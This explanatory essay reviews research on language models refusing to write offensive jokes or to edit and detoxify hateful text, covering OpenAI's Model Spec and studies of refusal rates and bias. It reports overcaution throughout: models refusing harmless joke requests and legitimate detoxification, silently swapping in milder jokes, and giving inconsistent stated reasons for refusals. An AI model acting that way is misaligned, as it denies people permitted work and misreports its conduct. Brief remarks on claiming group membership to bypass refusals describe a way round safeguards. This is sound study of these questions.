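| Make it harsher | Allowed | Not allowed |

The exception makes no difference to the accountant joke, because a user can set aside the default against abuse. OpenAI's list of protected characteristics ends in "etc.", so it may cover others, but profession is unlikely to be one of them. OpenAI's examples let a model write a flatmate advertisement that excludes parents, which suggests that the list does not cover every group. OpenAI's rules therefore do not explain why a model would refuse to write this joke but agree to edit it.

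Removing the offence from a hateful joke does not depend on the exception, because the result is not hateful and so the ban does not cover it. In February 2025 OpenAI described its limits on model behaviour as "a currently comprehensive snapshot" of the cases in which a model should hold back. Those cases do not include removing offence from a text, so refusing to do it would be a false refusal under OpenAI's rules.

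This holds only if the edit removes the offence. Removing the humour can leave the offence in place or make it plainer, because many hateful jokes imply a prejudice that the serious version may state outright. If the user asks the model to tone the joke down a little, the result may still demean the group. In both cases the output is hateful material drawn from the user's own text, so the answer is as unclear as it is for translation.

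When a user asks for a translation or a grammar check, their purpose can resolve some of the doubt. A moderator who explains that they need to judge a post has an analytical reason, which the ban on hateful content already allows. A request to translate the joke without any explanation is harder. OpenAI's instructions favour translating it, because they tell models to assume good intentions when the purpose is unclear and never to ask about a user's intent to decide whether to refuse.

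### GPT-4's behaviour and the date of the first draft

Horvitz and colleagues at Columbia reported GPT-4's refusals in early 2024, before the first draft of the *Model Spec*, which OpenAI dated 8 May 2024. OpenAI stated in that draft that it had not yet used the document in its current form, so the *Model Spec* cannot have caused the behaviour that Horvitz and colleagues saw.

An earlier version of this exception might have influenced GPT-4. OpenAI wrote that parts of the draft drew on documentation it had already used when training models on human ratings, and it intended the draft as guidance for researchers and data labellers. OpenAI had also said in its GPT-4 technical report that it trained the model to refuse certain instructions. The people who rated GPT-4's answers may well have had some instruction to accept edits of user-supplied text. But this is a guess, because OpenAI did not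 identify which parts of the draft came from the older documentation.

The guess may not be necessary, because the Columbia remark was about GPT-4 removing humour and offensiveness, and those edits need no exception. If OpenAI had trained GPT-4 only to avoid producing offensive text and had never considered editing, the model could still have refused to write offensive jokes and agreed to clean them up. To find out whether GPT-4 had learned something like the exception, researchers would need to test whether it would translate or correct offensive jokes that it refused to write.

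*SpecEval* (2025) found significant gaps between developers' written specifications and what their models do, so the *Model Spec* is an uncertain guide to behaviour even for models that OpenAI has trained with it.

### Minimal risk and edits in bulk

Horvitz and colleagues worried about a large collection of edits, each paired with its original. OpenAI's argument is about a single text and works less well for a collection.

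Let *H* stand for the harm that someone could be expected to do with the texts they hold. The marginal risk of editing is then

*H*(originals and edits) − *H*(originals)

An edit that leaves the user with one rude joke and its polite version adds practically nothing to what they already had. Ten thousand such edits may add something significant, because a person can use that many pairs to train a model, which they can't do with one pair.

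The premise that the user already has the content is also only partly true. In the bulk case, the user has the offensive texts, which are easy to find, but not the inoffensive versions, which the model supplies. Unlike the offensive output people usually worry about, every sentence the model writes is harmless, and the harmful use depends on keeping it next to the original.

OpenAI's point about other tools is also weaker here, because removing humour or offence takes more skill than most of its examples, which are encoding, formatting, spell-checking and translation. In the Columbia experiment, training data from the simple word-swapping program was clearly less useful than GPT-4's. In August 2025, however, OpenAI itself released two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, and offered them to teams that want to "run and customize" models. If such models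 edit jokes well enough, a refusal by ChatGPT would only inconvenience someone determined to build a collection. The marginal-risk argument would then regain some force, though for a different reason from the one OpenAI gives.

It would be difficult to write a rule for the model that stopped this. A ban on offensive output would not catch it, because the output is inoffensive. A ban on high volumes would also block content moderation and annotation, which people do in bulk and which OpenAI wants to protect. And the model may see only one joke in a single conversation. OpenAI tells its models to refuse help they would otherwise give when a user indicates an illicit purpose. That rule might apply to a user who said they planned to train a model for harassment, but the model would give the benefit of the doubt to anyone who didn't mention such a plan.

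OpenAI says other parts of the system should catch this sort of misuse. It writes that it "may apply additional precautions at a system level", such as blocking particular requests or "monitoring for unusual activity", and that the model will often lack the context to judge. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI similarly says that spam and scams are difficult to prevent through the model's behaviour because the harm comes from how people use the text afterwards.

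This is a reasonable division of labour, because the company's records can show thousands of similar edits from one account, while the model sees them one at a time. But "may apply" is not a commitment, and monitoring would face the same difficulty as a volume limit, because a firm that cleans up abusive posts and a person collecting pairs for training could send nearly identical requests. Monitoring also cannot cover people who run an open-weight model on their own computers. OpenAI's reasoning is convincing for the individual edits it was written for, but for bulk editing it relies on safeguards that the *Model Spec* mentions without describing.

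### Written rules from other developers

Anthropic takes a different approach to written guidance. According to *SpecEval*, it trains its Claude models against a "constitution" of behavioural principles and describes them as trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October 2026 revision has widened the difference.

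General principles leave the model to judge whether to translate a pasted joke, because helpfulness is a reason to do it and harmlessness may be a reason not to. OpenAI's exception specifically names translation, which makes it easier for an outsider to identify a false refusal. It also exposes gaps that would go unnoticed in a broad principle, such as the uncertain status of hateful content. Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 model lists hateful activities among the risks that training should reduce, a category broad enough to leave similar room for judgement.

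Google's developer guide describes filters on both requests and answers. When a user pastes a hateful post and asks for a clean version, the request itself contains the offensive text. If a developer has switched on a strict filter, it could block the request before the model can remove anything. An exception like OpenAI's, which is a rule for the model, would not help unless the filter also considered what the user wanted done with the text.

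Other companies are free to copy OpenAI's wording. When OpenAI announced the February 2025 version in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it placed the document in the public domain and invited developers and researchers to adapt it.

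## When models refuse to write jokes

Horvitz and colleagues did not make clear whether GPT-4 had refused to write offensive jokes from scratch or only to turn serious headlines into offensive ones. Other users did see GPT-4 refuse plain requests for new jokes. *ChatGPT avoids Muslim jokes, but antisemitic ones are fine*, a Ynetnews story from when only paying ChatGPT users could use GPT-4, reports that the model consistently refused to tell jokes about Muslims but told jokes about Jews without hesitation, including some with antisemitic stereotypes. The free version, which ran on GPT-3.5, refused both. The story gives no counts, but it suggests that GPT-4's refusals depended on who the joke was about, which researchers have since tested on a much larger scale.

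### Swapping the teller and the target

*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) asked five models for jokes in which one kind of person makes fun of another, then swapped the two roles. For example, a model might write a janitor's joke about a software engineer but refuse to write the engineer's joke about the janitor.

The researchers wrote 80 request templates with blanks for the teller and the target. Forty were openly hostile and used words like "mock" and "belittle". One asked for a line for a YouTube video mocking someone's appearance. The other forty asked for something harmless, such as a lighthearted workshop joke about how someone solves problems. The researchers filled the blanks from a list of 33 identities in ten categories, including race, religion, wealth and profession, and took the teller and the target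 from the same category. They also ran every template with no teller. This came to 12,320 requests per model, or 61,600 in total.

The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Reasoner, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4. Newer models have since overtaken all five. The team chose Grok to see whether a model with looser restrictions would behave differently.

GPT-4o judged whether each reply delivered the joke. Because GPT-4o was also one of the models being tested, the team compared its judgments with a human annotator's on 1,540 replies, and the two agreed on 97%. A second judge, a version of Meta's Llama 3, found a bias in the same direction as GPT-4o did for 42 of the 44 pairs of identities.

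If *R*(A→B) is the share of requests that a model refuses when A jokes about B, the main measure is the gap

|*R*(A→B) − *R*(B→A)|

The table gives the pair with the widest gap in each category, in percentage points.

| Request that models refused more often | Claude | GPT-4o | DeepSeek | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy person about a poor person | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
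| Able-bodied person about a physically disabled person | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| White person about a Black person | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Straight person about a gay person | 45.0 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| American about a Yemeni | 46.3 | 23.8 | 28.8 | 35.0 | 5.0 |
| Skinny person about a fat person | 27.5 | 43.8 | 36.3 | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| Software engineer about a janitor | 33.8 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 35.0 | 2.5 |
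| Man about a woman | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |
| Atheist about a Jewish person | 31.3 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 8.8 | 3.8 |
| Teenager about a senior citizen | 31.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 1.3 |

The largest gap, given in the paper's abstract as jokes refused "up to 67.5% more often", is a difference in percentage points. Of the 80 requests, Claude refused 54 more when the wealthy person was the teller than when the poor person was. Many other pairs had much smaller gaps, such as an average of 3.5 points between Christians and atheists. Grok's gaps were statistically significant only for race and disability. That does not necessarily make Grok fairer, because a model that refuses almost nothing cannot have a large gap.

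Kim and colleagues conclude that the models refuse jokes that "punch down", meaning jokes by people with more power about people with less, and more readily write jokes that "punch up". This makes it sound as though the teller matters a great deal, but the team's own figures suggest that the target usually matters more. The researchers define the speaker effect, *E*(A→B), as the change in the refusal rate when a request names A as the teller instead of naming nobody. It follows that

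*R*(A→B) − *R*(B→A) = [*R*(B) − *R*(A)] + [*E*(A→B) − *E*(B→A)]

where *R*(B) is the refusal rate for jokes about B with no teller. The first bracket depends only on the targets and the second only on the effect of naming a teller. For GPT-4o and the skinny and fat pair, the first bracket comes to 52.5 points and the second to −8.75, so naming the teller made the gap smaller. For the wealthy and poor pair, the team lists no significant speaker effect in either direction for any model. Claude's record gap therefore seems to come mostly from a reluctance to joke about poor people, whoever is telling the joke. Disability is a partial exception, since DeepSeek's refusal rate for jokes about able-bodied people fell by 21 points when the teller was physically disabled.

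The teller's identity mattered most when people joked about their own group. In every model except Grok, saying that the teller belonged to the group lowered the refusal rate for all 33 identities. The largest drop was 45 percentage points, for GPT-4o when a fat person joked about fat people. Refusals also fell when white people joked about white people.

The models also refused many harmless requests. Averaged over the four models other than Grok, the refusal rate was 71% when an American joked about a Chinese person and 41% when a Chinese person joked about an American. Only half the requests were hostile, so even if the models refused every hostile request about Chinese people, they must have refused at least 42% of the harmless ones. They must also have fulfilled at least 18% of the hostile requests about Americans. The models therefore failed both parts of the team's standard, which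 is to refuse hostile requests in both directions and write the harmless jokes.

Written rules do not fully explain the pattern either. OpenAI's ban on hateful content probably does not cover professions, yet GPT-4o refused jokes about janitors far more often than jokes about software engineers.

The team ran two further experiments on how models interpret jokes. In the first, the models read a joke that one person tells another and judged whether the teller meant harm. The jokes themselves did not mention anyone's identity. The models inferred malice 46.2% of the time when an able-bodied person told the joke to a physically disabled person, and 21.4% of the time when the roles were reversed. In the second, the models wrote the listener's reply, which was colder when the teller belonged to a more privileged group. These models apparently treat identity as evidence of intent. This could help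 explain the refusals, but the team did not test whether it causes them.

### Open and silent substitutes

Kim and colleagues distinguish four ways a model can avoid writing a joke without declining outright. Suppose a user wants a cutting joke about accountants.

| Type of reply | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | A statement that the model won't write the joke |
| Suggested alternative | A refusal, plus advice to try humour about office life instead |
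| Open substitute | A refusal, plus a gentle joke about spreadsheets |
| Silent substitute | A gentle joke about spreadsheets, with no mention of a refusal |

The paper calls the last two "explicit" and "implicit" alternatives. All four count as refusals because the user does not get the joke they asked for. If the model writes the cutting joke and adds a lecture, it counts as compliance, so these refusal rates are not directly comparable with those of Im and colleagues, which include partial refusals.

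The models refused in different ways. Claude's refusals were direct 86.7% of the time, while DeepSeek usually suggested another approach (72.9%). GPT-4o used both direct refusals (42.4%) and substitute jokes (34.5%), in proportions that depended on who was joking about whom. When a white person joked about a Black person, 62.7% of its refusals were direct. With the roles reversed, 25.0% were direct and 47.5% included a substitute joke. Counting refusals alone would not show this difference in treatment.

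Silent substitutes are the hardest type for a user to notice and for a researcher to interpret. Someone who asks for a satirical joke about a landlord and gets a mild one about rent may conclude that the model isn't very funny. A researcher can't easily tell why the model changed the joke, because it may have misread the request. In one example from the team's instructions to the judge, a request for a joke about an American's lack of money gets a joke about chewing gum crossing the road, which could equally be due to caution or incompetence.

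### Political satire and newer models

The closest test of newer models concerns political leaders instead of identity groups. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions on what people may post, asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems criticising governments and their leaders. The models came from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and included Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. According to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), the requests included limericks, so at least part of the test involved comic writing.

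The models refused 14% of requests about places where people may freely criticise the government, such as Chile, Japan and the United States. They refused 34% of requests about places that restrict such criticism, such as Cambodia, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. The board sent its requests from an Australian internet address, so the users' location does not explain the difference.

The models were more protective of rulers who can imprison critics than of elected leaders, which does not fit the idea that they simply favour jokes about the powerful. Perhaps they associate certain subjects with danger, either to the target or to the person making the joke. The board did not find a cause, and it used only a small number of prompts.

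The board also found that models' explanations for their refusals were unreliable. When asked for flyers criticising Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, some models refused and cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, but then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles III. Researchers therefore can't rely on a model's stated reason to learn why it refused a joke.

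### Stereotypes in the jokes that models do write

Refusing requests for offensive jokes protects people only if offensive jokes come mainly from such requests. *Engagement Undermines Safety* (Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026; first preprint October 2025) examines what models write when the request seems innocent.

The team took a large collection of jokes from Reddit and picked out those that relied on stereotypes. They removed the punchlines and kept 10,000 openings that contained no stereotype. The team then asked six open-weight models from the OLMo, Llama and Mistral families to finish each joke five times and make it funny. In a second round, they asked the models to do this in the style of famous comedians such as Robin Williams.

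The researchers measured stereotypes and toxicity with small classifiers trained for the purpose and with a language model that rated each joke on a three-point scale. The figures are averages over the six models.

| Share of jokes labelled | Ordinary request | In a comedian's style |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical, by the classifier | 54.9% | 59.1% |
| Stereotypical, by the language model | 57.8% | 58.7% |
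| Toxic, by the classifier | 70.9% | 75.8% |
| Toxic, by the language model | 34.6% | 39.3% |

More than half of the jokes contained a stereotype even though the openings did not. This rate doesn't apply to jokes in general, because every opening came from a joke that originally ended in a stereotype, and some openings probably lead to one. The toxicity figures are much less certain, since one method's estimate was twice the other's.

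Dogra and colleagues then examined whether harmful jokes score as funnier. They used a program trained on Reddit users' votes to predict how funny people would find a joke, and took the highest-scoring of the five endings for each opening. The average score rose from 0.834 for jokes without stereotypes to 0.891 for strongly stereotypical ones, and from 0.844 for non-toxic jokes to 0.900 for severely toxic ones. Both increases are about 7%. (The 10% to 21% in the paper's abstract refers to larger effects in individual models.) The language model that rated the jokes also scored harmful ones as funnier. It rated 80.9% of the strongly stereotypical jokes as hilarious, but it gave that rating so readily that 68.7% of those with no stereotype received it too.

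The team suggests that adding a stereotype causes the higher score. The averages don't quite establish this, because they compare winning jokes from different openings, and some openings may be better. The effect also varied by subject. In one OLMo model, jokes with gender stereotypes scored highest (0.780), but jokes with racial stereotypes scored lowest (0.612), below jokes that mentioned no such group (0.669).

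The evidence from people comes from the Columbia experiment's satirical headlines and the students' ratings of them. Among GPT-4's headlines, 8 of the 39 that students found funny (20.5%) contained a stereotype, compared with 5 of the other 55 (9.1%). With so few headlines, the difference could easily be chance. The toxicity ratings for this part are hard to trust because the language model labelled more than 80% of the serious headlines toxic.

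One possible reason for all the stereotypes is that they are easy to predict. The team measured how unexpected each punchline was to the model that wrote it, using the average

*S* = −(1/*n*) Σ log *P*(*w*ᵢ)

where *n* is the number of words or word pieces in the punchline and *P*(*w*ᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to each one after reading everything before it. A higher *S* means a more surprising punchline. In the OLMo models, *S* fell from 2.83 for jokes without stereotypes to 2.76 for strongly stereotypical ones, so the stereotype was the more expected ending. In the other three models it rose, from 2.65 to 2.75. If the preference for likely words does hold models back, as Horvitz and colleagues suggested, a stereotype might offer the OLMo models an ending that is both likely and recognisable as a joke. The differences are small, though, and Dogra and colleagues acknowledge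 that stereotypes may be predictable in any kind of writing.

Telling the models to finish the joke "without being offensive" helped only a little. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo model, the share of stereotypical jokes fell from 60.9% to 51.6%, and in a small Mistral model from 60.9% to 43.9%. Toxicity fell by two points or less in both.

Even a model that had learned to refuse every request for an offensive joke would have had no reason to refuse these openings, and about half of its jokes might still have relied on stereotypes. Judging the finished joke, as OpenAI has done since GPT-5, addresses the problem more directly. But it requires a reliable judge, and in this study one method classified a third of the jokes as toxic while the other classified more than two-thirds that way. Systems that write many jokes and keep the funniest could make the problem worse if their measure of funniness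 gives stereotyped jokes higher scores.

These findings do not show that refusals are useless. The six models were fairly small, and the largest commercial models may write fewer stereotypes. The requests were also harmless, so the study cannot show how much worse the jokes would have been if users had asked for offensive ones.

### Twenty comedians in 2023

Professional comedians had complained about refusals well before these experiments. Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2024) ran workshops with twenty comedians for *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, ten at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023 and ten online. Each comedian spent about 45 minutes writing material with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, filled in questionnaires and joined a group discussion.

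The comedians used the models to brainstorm, translate, criticise drafts and plan sketches. Many found them useful for a quick first draft but had to supply the jokes themselves. One compared the output to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". The models averaged 54.6 on a standard index of how well a tool supports creative work, where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent.

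The comedians had trouble getting the models to write sexually suggestive material, dark humour and offensive jokes. One who often writes dark material said the model seemed to take it as a sign of suicidal thoughts and stopped producing any. Another objected that the model was making editorial decisions too early. Comedians often write something unacceptable first and then decide whether to soften it, cut it or keep it, and a refusal takes that decision away from them.

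The charge of censorship was mainly about whose material the models refused. One participant asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and got a statement about respect and inclusion, while another found that the model would write one from a white man's point of view. A third said that the model took the gay language out of a show about who decides what is acceptable. A fourth could not use the words "white supremacy" or "terrorist" and had to find other ways to make the same point. In these cases, a precaution meant to protect minorities made it harder for them to write about their own lives.

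Mirowski and colleagues explain the problem by distinguishing harmful speech from offensive speech. Following earlier work by Díaz and colleagues, they describe offensive language as language that is known for giving offence but may not offend in a particular setting. Members of a group may, for instance, reclaim a slur by using it among themselves, and drag performers trade mock insults. Such language can be a form of resistance when it mocks those in power or takes the force out of an insult. Harmful speech is meant to silence or degrade people. The words can be identical, so a system that looks only at the words will suppress both. They note that automatic moderation on social media had already made this mistake with drag queens' posts.

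These are the opinions of twenty people, and the researchers had a stake in the subject. They worked at Google DeepMind, whose parent company made Bard, and two of them also perform comedy with AI. They expected complaints about censorship and asked about moderation directly. All the participants already used AI in their work, so the study did not include comedians who had rejected it. The contrast between the Asian woman and the white man comes from a few attempts on models that are now several generations old.

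Still, the much larger test by Kim and colleagues similarly found that models refused jokes about less privileged groups far more often. The models were also more willing to write a joke about a group when the request said that the teller belonged to it, which suggests a partial remedy. An Asian comedian who mentioned being Asian might have been refused less often by the models of 2024 and 2025.

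### Whether a model should refuse

One argument for caution is that a chat model has only the text of the request, whereas a comedian knows who is on stage, who is in the audience and what the audience expects of a late-night show. A user can also send the model's joke to anyone, including the person it mocks. Mirowski and colleagues accept that there are safety reasons for widely available models to avoid dark and offensive humour. They also raise the objection to their own position that a model, unlike a comedian, cannot answer to an audience for an offensive joke or speak as a member of a group.

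A user can describe the setting, but anyone can type "I am Asian". Kim and colleagues found that models are more lenient towards people who joke about their own group, which helps honest comedians but also gives dishonest users an easy way round the refusal. A model that ignored such statements would be harder to fool, but it would treat a comedian's joke about their own disability like the same joke from someone without that disability.

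Demeaning jokes may also reinforce prejudice. A joke can present a stereotype as something everybody already believes, and a listener who objects risks looking humourless. A popular model could write versions of such a joke for far more people than a comedian reaches in one show. The argument is plausible, but none of these studies measured whether jokes changed anyone's attitudes. Kim and colleagues asked models to imagine how listeners would react, which is not evidence of how people actually react.

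Mirowski and colleagues recognise that people have used comedy to spread hateful stereotypes, but they classify this as hate speech and leave it out of their argument. That works as a definition but gives a model little help, because the model still has to decide which requests are satire and which are hate. The researchers propose that communities of artists adapt models to their own standards, and some of the comedians wanted to control the filters. Either approach would suit a theatre company better than a general chatbot, whose users have no shared standards. The researchers admit that leaving the prevention of harm to a small community also carries risks.

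Researchers also disagree about what fairness requires. Kim and colleagues think that a model should refuse a malicious joke by a gay person about straight people just as it should refuse the reverse. Mirowski and colleagues treat jokes against the powerful as a legitimate purpose of comedy, so they would presumably allow more malicious jokes by gay people about straight people than the reverse. Kim and colleagues' standard is easier for a model to apply because it does not require ranking groups by power, but it makes no allowance for satire that targets the powerful. More data on refusal rates would not settle this, because the disagreement is about values.

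Refusing is reasonable when a request openly asks the model to degrade a group, but not when a request for a lighthearted joke merely mentions that someone is Chinese or disabled. The models that Kim and colleagues tested evidently often refused requests of the second kind. When a model declines, refusing openly is better than silently writing something else, because the user at least knows to rephrase the request or write the joke without help.

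Refusals now seem to annoy working comedians more than they stop them. Cui, Yue and colleagues surveyed 45 stand-up comedians in a community that performs in Chinese and English for *Refusal is Not Safety!* (2026). Of those who used language models, 31.4% had encountered safety refusals, but only 5.7% encountered them often. Those who had encountered refusals were keener than the others to use models more in future, perhaps because heavy users run into more refusals. More of the comedians used models to refine and review scripts they had already written (71.1%) than to find ideas (46.7%), and the refusals they reported came when they submitted their own material.

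## When models refuse to edit hateful text

Models sometimes refuse to edit text that users paste in. The stand-up comedians whom Cui and colleagues surveyed ran into refusals when they gave models their own scripts. Some models even refuse to make a hateful post harmless. Im and colleagues asked nine models to detoxify about 47,000 hateful or offensive English posts, and the models refused between 2.7% and 32.5% of the time, depending on the model and the source of the posts.

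### Toxic posts and acceptable tasks

These are false refusals under the distinction that Im and colleagues draw between a toxic text and an inadmissible task. Formally, they treat each input *x* as an instruction combined with a post, and describe it with two functions:

- *t*(*x*) is 1 if the post is toxic and 0 if it is not.
- *g*(*x*) is 1 if the task is inadmissible, such as endorsing hatred, and 0 if it is admissible.

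A third function, *r*, is 1 if the model's reply *M*(*x*) is a refusal. The false refusals are then

*F* = {*x* : *g*(*x*) = 0 and *r*(*M*(*x*)) = 1}

Correct refusals are those where *g*(*x*) = 1. Neither definition includes *t*(*x*), so the toxicity of a post never justifies a refusal by itself.

The researchers told every model to detoxify the text while preserving its original meaning. They treated this task as admissible, so *g*(*x*) was always 0 and every refusal was, by definition, a false refusal.

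Removing the toxicity from a post while keeping its meaning works well when the post is merely rude. El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification*, give the example of someone who swears while dismissing another person's opinion. "I don't care about your opinion!" means the same thing without the swearing. But they also point out that some messages are toxic whatever the wording, and that a thorough edit may have to change their meaning. A post whose whole point is that some nationality is inferior has no harmless version with the same meaning. A model can't fully follow the instruction in that case, so refusing is arguably not a mistake, although a rewrite without the insult would usually be more useful. Some of the refusals that Im and colleagues count as false are therefore debatable.

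### Refusal rates in English

The team took the English posts from three existing collections and removed any labelled neutral or normal. The nine models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, plus seven open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. The team left all settings at their defaults and gave the models no further instructions.

| Collection | Posts | Refusal rates |
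|---|---|---|
| Davidson | About 20,000 | From 2.7% (Qwen3 30B) to 16.9% (Mistral) |
| ParaDetox | About 15,000 | From 3.7% (Mixtral) to 20.1% (Gemma 3 27B) |
| HateXplain | About 12,000 | 11.8% (GPT-4o mini), 19.4% (GPT-3.5), 26.4% (Mistral), 32.5% (Mixtral) |

Mixtral had the lowest refusal rate on ParaDetox and the highest on HateXplain, where it refused almost nine times as often. It is therefore misleading to call a model willing or unwilling to detoxify text without saying what kind of text. Model size doesn't explain much of the variation in refusal rates. Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B are similar in size, but one had the lowest rate on Davidson and the other had the highest on ParaDetox.

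Im and colleagues think the models refused HateXplain posts so often because these posts name many more social groups. The instruction could be another reason, because removing what is offensive in a post can conflict with keeping its meaning. It is easier to take the swearing out of a rude post than to take the hatred out of an attack on a group, so a collection full of such attacks would presumably produce more refusals.

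Even the highest of these rates is well below what researchers have found for requests to write hateful text. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B for new text demeaning one of 41 groups, such as a blog post arguing that people of some nationality don't deserve good healthcare. They first searched the replies for each model's stock refusal phrases, and this alone identified about 72% of the replies as full refusals. (Such a search worked well on models of that generation. Li and colleagues found that 72% of GPT-4o's bare refusals were the same sentence.)

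The two studies used different models and texts, so the comparison is rough, but it supports the idea that models are more willing to remove hatred than to write it. The Columbia team's remark that GPT-4 "had no trouble" with such edits does not apply to all models, since someone using Mixtral to clean up HateXplain would have had trouble with about one post in three.

### Toxicity and swear words

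To find out what triggers the refusals, Im and colleagues compared the toxicity of the refused posts with that of the rest, using a separate classifier that scores toxicity from 0 to 1. The average Davidson post scored 0.841, and the posts each model refused averaged higher, except for Mistral's, which averaged 0.839. On ParaDetox, the posts that Mistral and Gemma 2 9B refused were slightly less toxic than average but still scored 0.91 and 0.86, because the whole collection is highly toxic. On HateXplain, the refused posts were substantially more toxic than average.

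However, the refused HateXplain posts were less toxic than the refused posts from the other two collections. Toxicity therefore helps explain which posts a model refuses within a collection, but not why the models refused HateXplain posts most often. The number of posts that name a group may better explain HateXplain's higher refusal rate.

Swear words seem to matter less. They appeared in about 50% of the refused Davidson posts, 60% of the refused ParaDetox posts and only 20% of the refused HateXplain posts, so swearing doesn't explain most of the HateXplain refusals. The other two figures are harder to interpret because they depend on how common swearing is in the whole collection. If half of all Davidson posts contain a swear word, swearing made no difference to the refusals, but if 80% do, the models were less likely to refuse a post with swearing. The length and grammatical complexity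 of a post made little difference.

Other words can still trigger a refusal. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), a set of tests for needless refusals that shares some authors with the detoxification study, describes a model that refused to explain the history of the Taliban because it reacted to the name instead of the question. "Taliban" is not a swear word but names a political and religious group, so the example fits the HateXplain results quite well.

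### The bias ratio

Im and colleagues also tested whether refusals depend on whom a post attacks. Phi-4, a small language model from Microsoft, sorted the posts into categories such as religion and age, and could put one post in several categories. The team divided each category's share of the refusals by its share of the data to get a bias ratio.

Suppose a collection has 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 attack a nationality. A model refuses 800 of the 10,000, and 130 of those 800 attack a nationality. The ratio is

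*R* = (130 / 800) ÷ (1,000 / 10,000) = 0.1625 ÷ 0.10 ≈ 1.63

A ratio above 1 means the category is overrepresented among the refusals. If each post belongs to only one category, the ratio also equals the category's refusal rate divided by the overall refusal rate. In the example, the model refuses 13% of the posts about nationality and 8% of all posts, and 13 ÷ 8 is again about 1.63. The ratio therefore does not measure how often a model refuses overall. A model that refused 2% of all posts would have the same ratio if it refused about 3% of those about nationality.

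The table gives the mean for the nine models across the three English collections, along with the lowest and highest figures for individual models.

| What the post attacks | Mean ratio | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.63 | 1.22 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 1.94 (Mistral 7B) |
| Religion | 1.49 | 1.15 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 1.81 (Mistral 7B) |
| Political ideology | 1.36 | 1.11 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 1.52 (Gemma 3 27B) |
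| Race or ethnicity | 1.16 | 0.86 (Gemma 3 27B) | 1.32 (Gemma 2 9B) |
| Ability | 0.99 | 0.95 (Qwen3 30B) | 1.01 (Mixtral, Gemma 3 27B) |
| Body type | 0.96 | 0.89 (GPT-4o mini) | 1.05 (Mixtral) |
| Gender and sex | 0.81 | 0.73 (Mixtral) | 0.90 (Qwen3 30B) |

(The figures for individual models average out slightly differently, at 1.60 for nationality and 0.79 for gender and sex.)

Every model had ratios above 1 for the first three categories and below 1 for gender and sex. The results for race were less consistent, and those for sexual orientation varied even more, from 0.70 for Mixtral to 1.43 for GPT-4o mini. The low ratio for gender helps anyone who wants to clean up sexist posts, but it could also mean that the models are worse at recognising sexism, which would be a drawback in other tasks.

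Khorramrouz and Levy found similar differences when they asked models to write hateful text. All the models were especially likely to refuse requests about Mexicans among nationalities, and about Jews and Muslims among religions. They were least likely to refuse requests about Americans, Canadians, the French and Taoists. Refusing to write an attack on Muslims spares them that attack, but refusing to help a moderator clean up one that somebody has already posted leaves it as it was. If models refuse both requests because the requests mention Muslims, the caution that protects Muslims also gives them worse service.

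### Refusals in other languages

Im and colleagues repeated the test with five of the models on posts in French, Spanish, German, Chinese and Korean. Most of the refusal rates were lower than in English. Spanish had the highest, with Gemma 2 9B refusing more than 40% of posts, and Chinese had the lowest, with GPT-4o mini refusing 0.44%. The posts in each language came from different collections, so language may not be the cause of these differences.

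Political ideology had the highest bias ratio in every language except German, where race and ethnicity came first and socioeconomic class second. Nationality, which came first in English, had a fairly low ratio in French. Im and colleagues suggest that swearing plays a larger part in Spanish, because more than a quarter of the Spanish posts that Gemma 2 9B refused contained swear words, compared with 8% or less for any model in French. However, the Spanish collection may simply contain more swearing.

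A low refusal rate does not mean a model edits well. Im and colleagues suspect the models refused so few Chinese posts because they didn't detect how toxic the posts were. El Attar and colleagues, who measured the quality of edits rather than how often models refused, had GPT-4.1 mini detoxify posts in 15 languages. They combined measures of toxicity, preserved meaning and fluency into a score from 0 to 1. With a plain instruction to detoxify, the model scored 0.52 in English and 0.11 in Chinese. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, since every model they tested did poorly in Chinese.

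### How reliable the rates are

Im and colleagues include partial refusals in their refusal rates, so those rates overstate how often a user would get nothing useful. A moderator, for example, can delete a lecture from the end of a usable rewrite. Khorramrouz and Levy categorize partial refusals separately, which is more informative.

Phi-4 also classified which replies were refusals. In a check of 200 replies, half of which it had marked as refusals, it agreed with the human verdict on 87%. The two human annotators agreed with each other on 94.5%. Phi-4's agreement with the human verdict is high enough to show that refusals were common, but the lowest rates are uncertain. If Phi-4 missed three refusals per 100 replies it passed, the true rate for Qwen3 30B on Davidson would be about 6% instead of 2.7%. The true rate could also be lower if Phi-4 wrongly marked some good edits as refusals.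 Phi-4 assigned the categories as well, so its mistakes could also affect the bias ratios.

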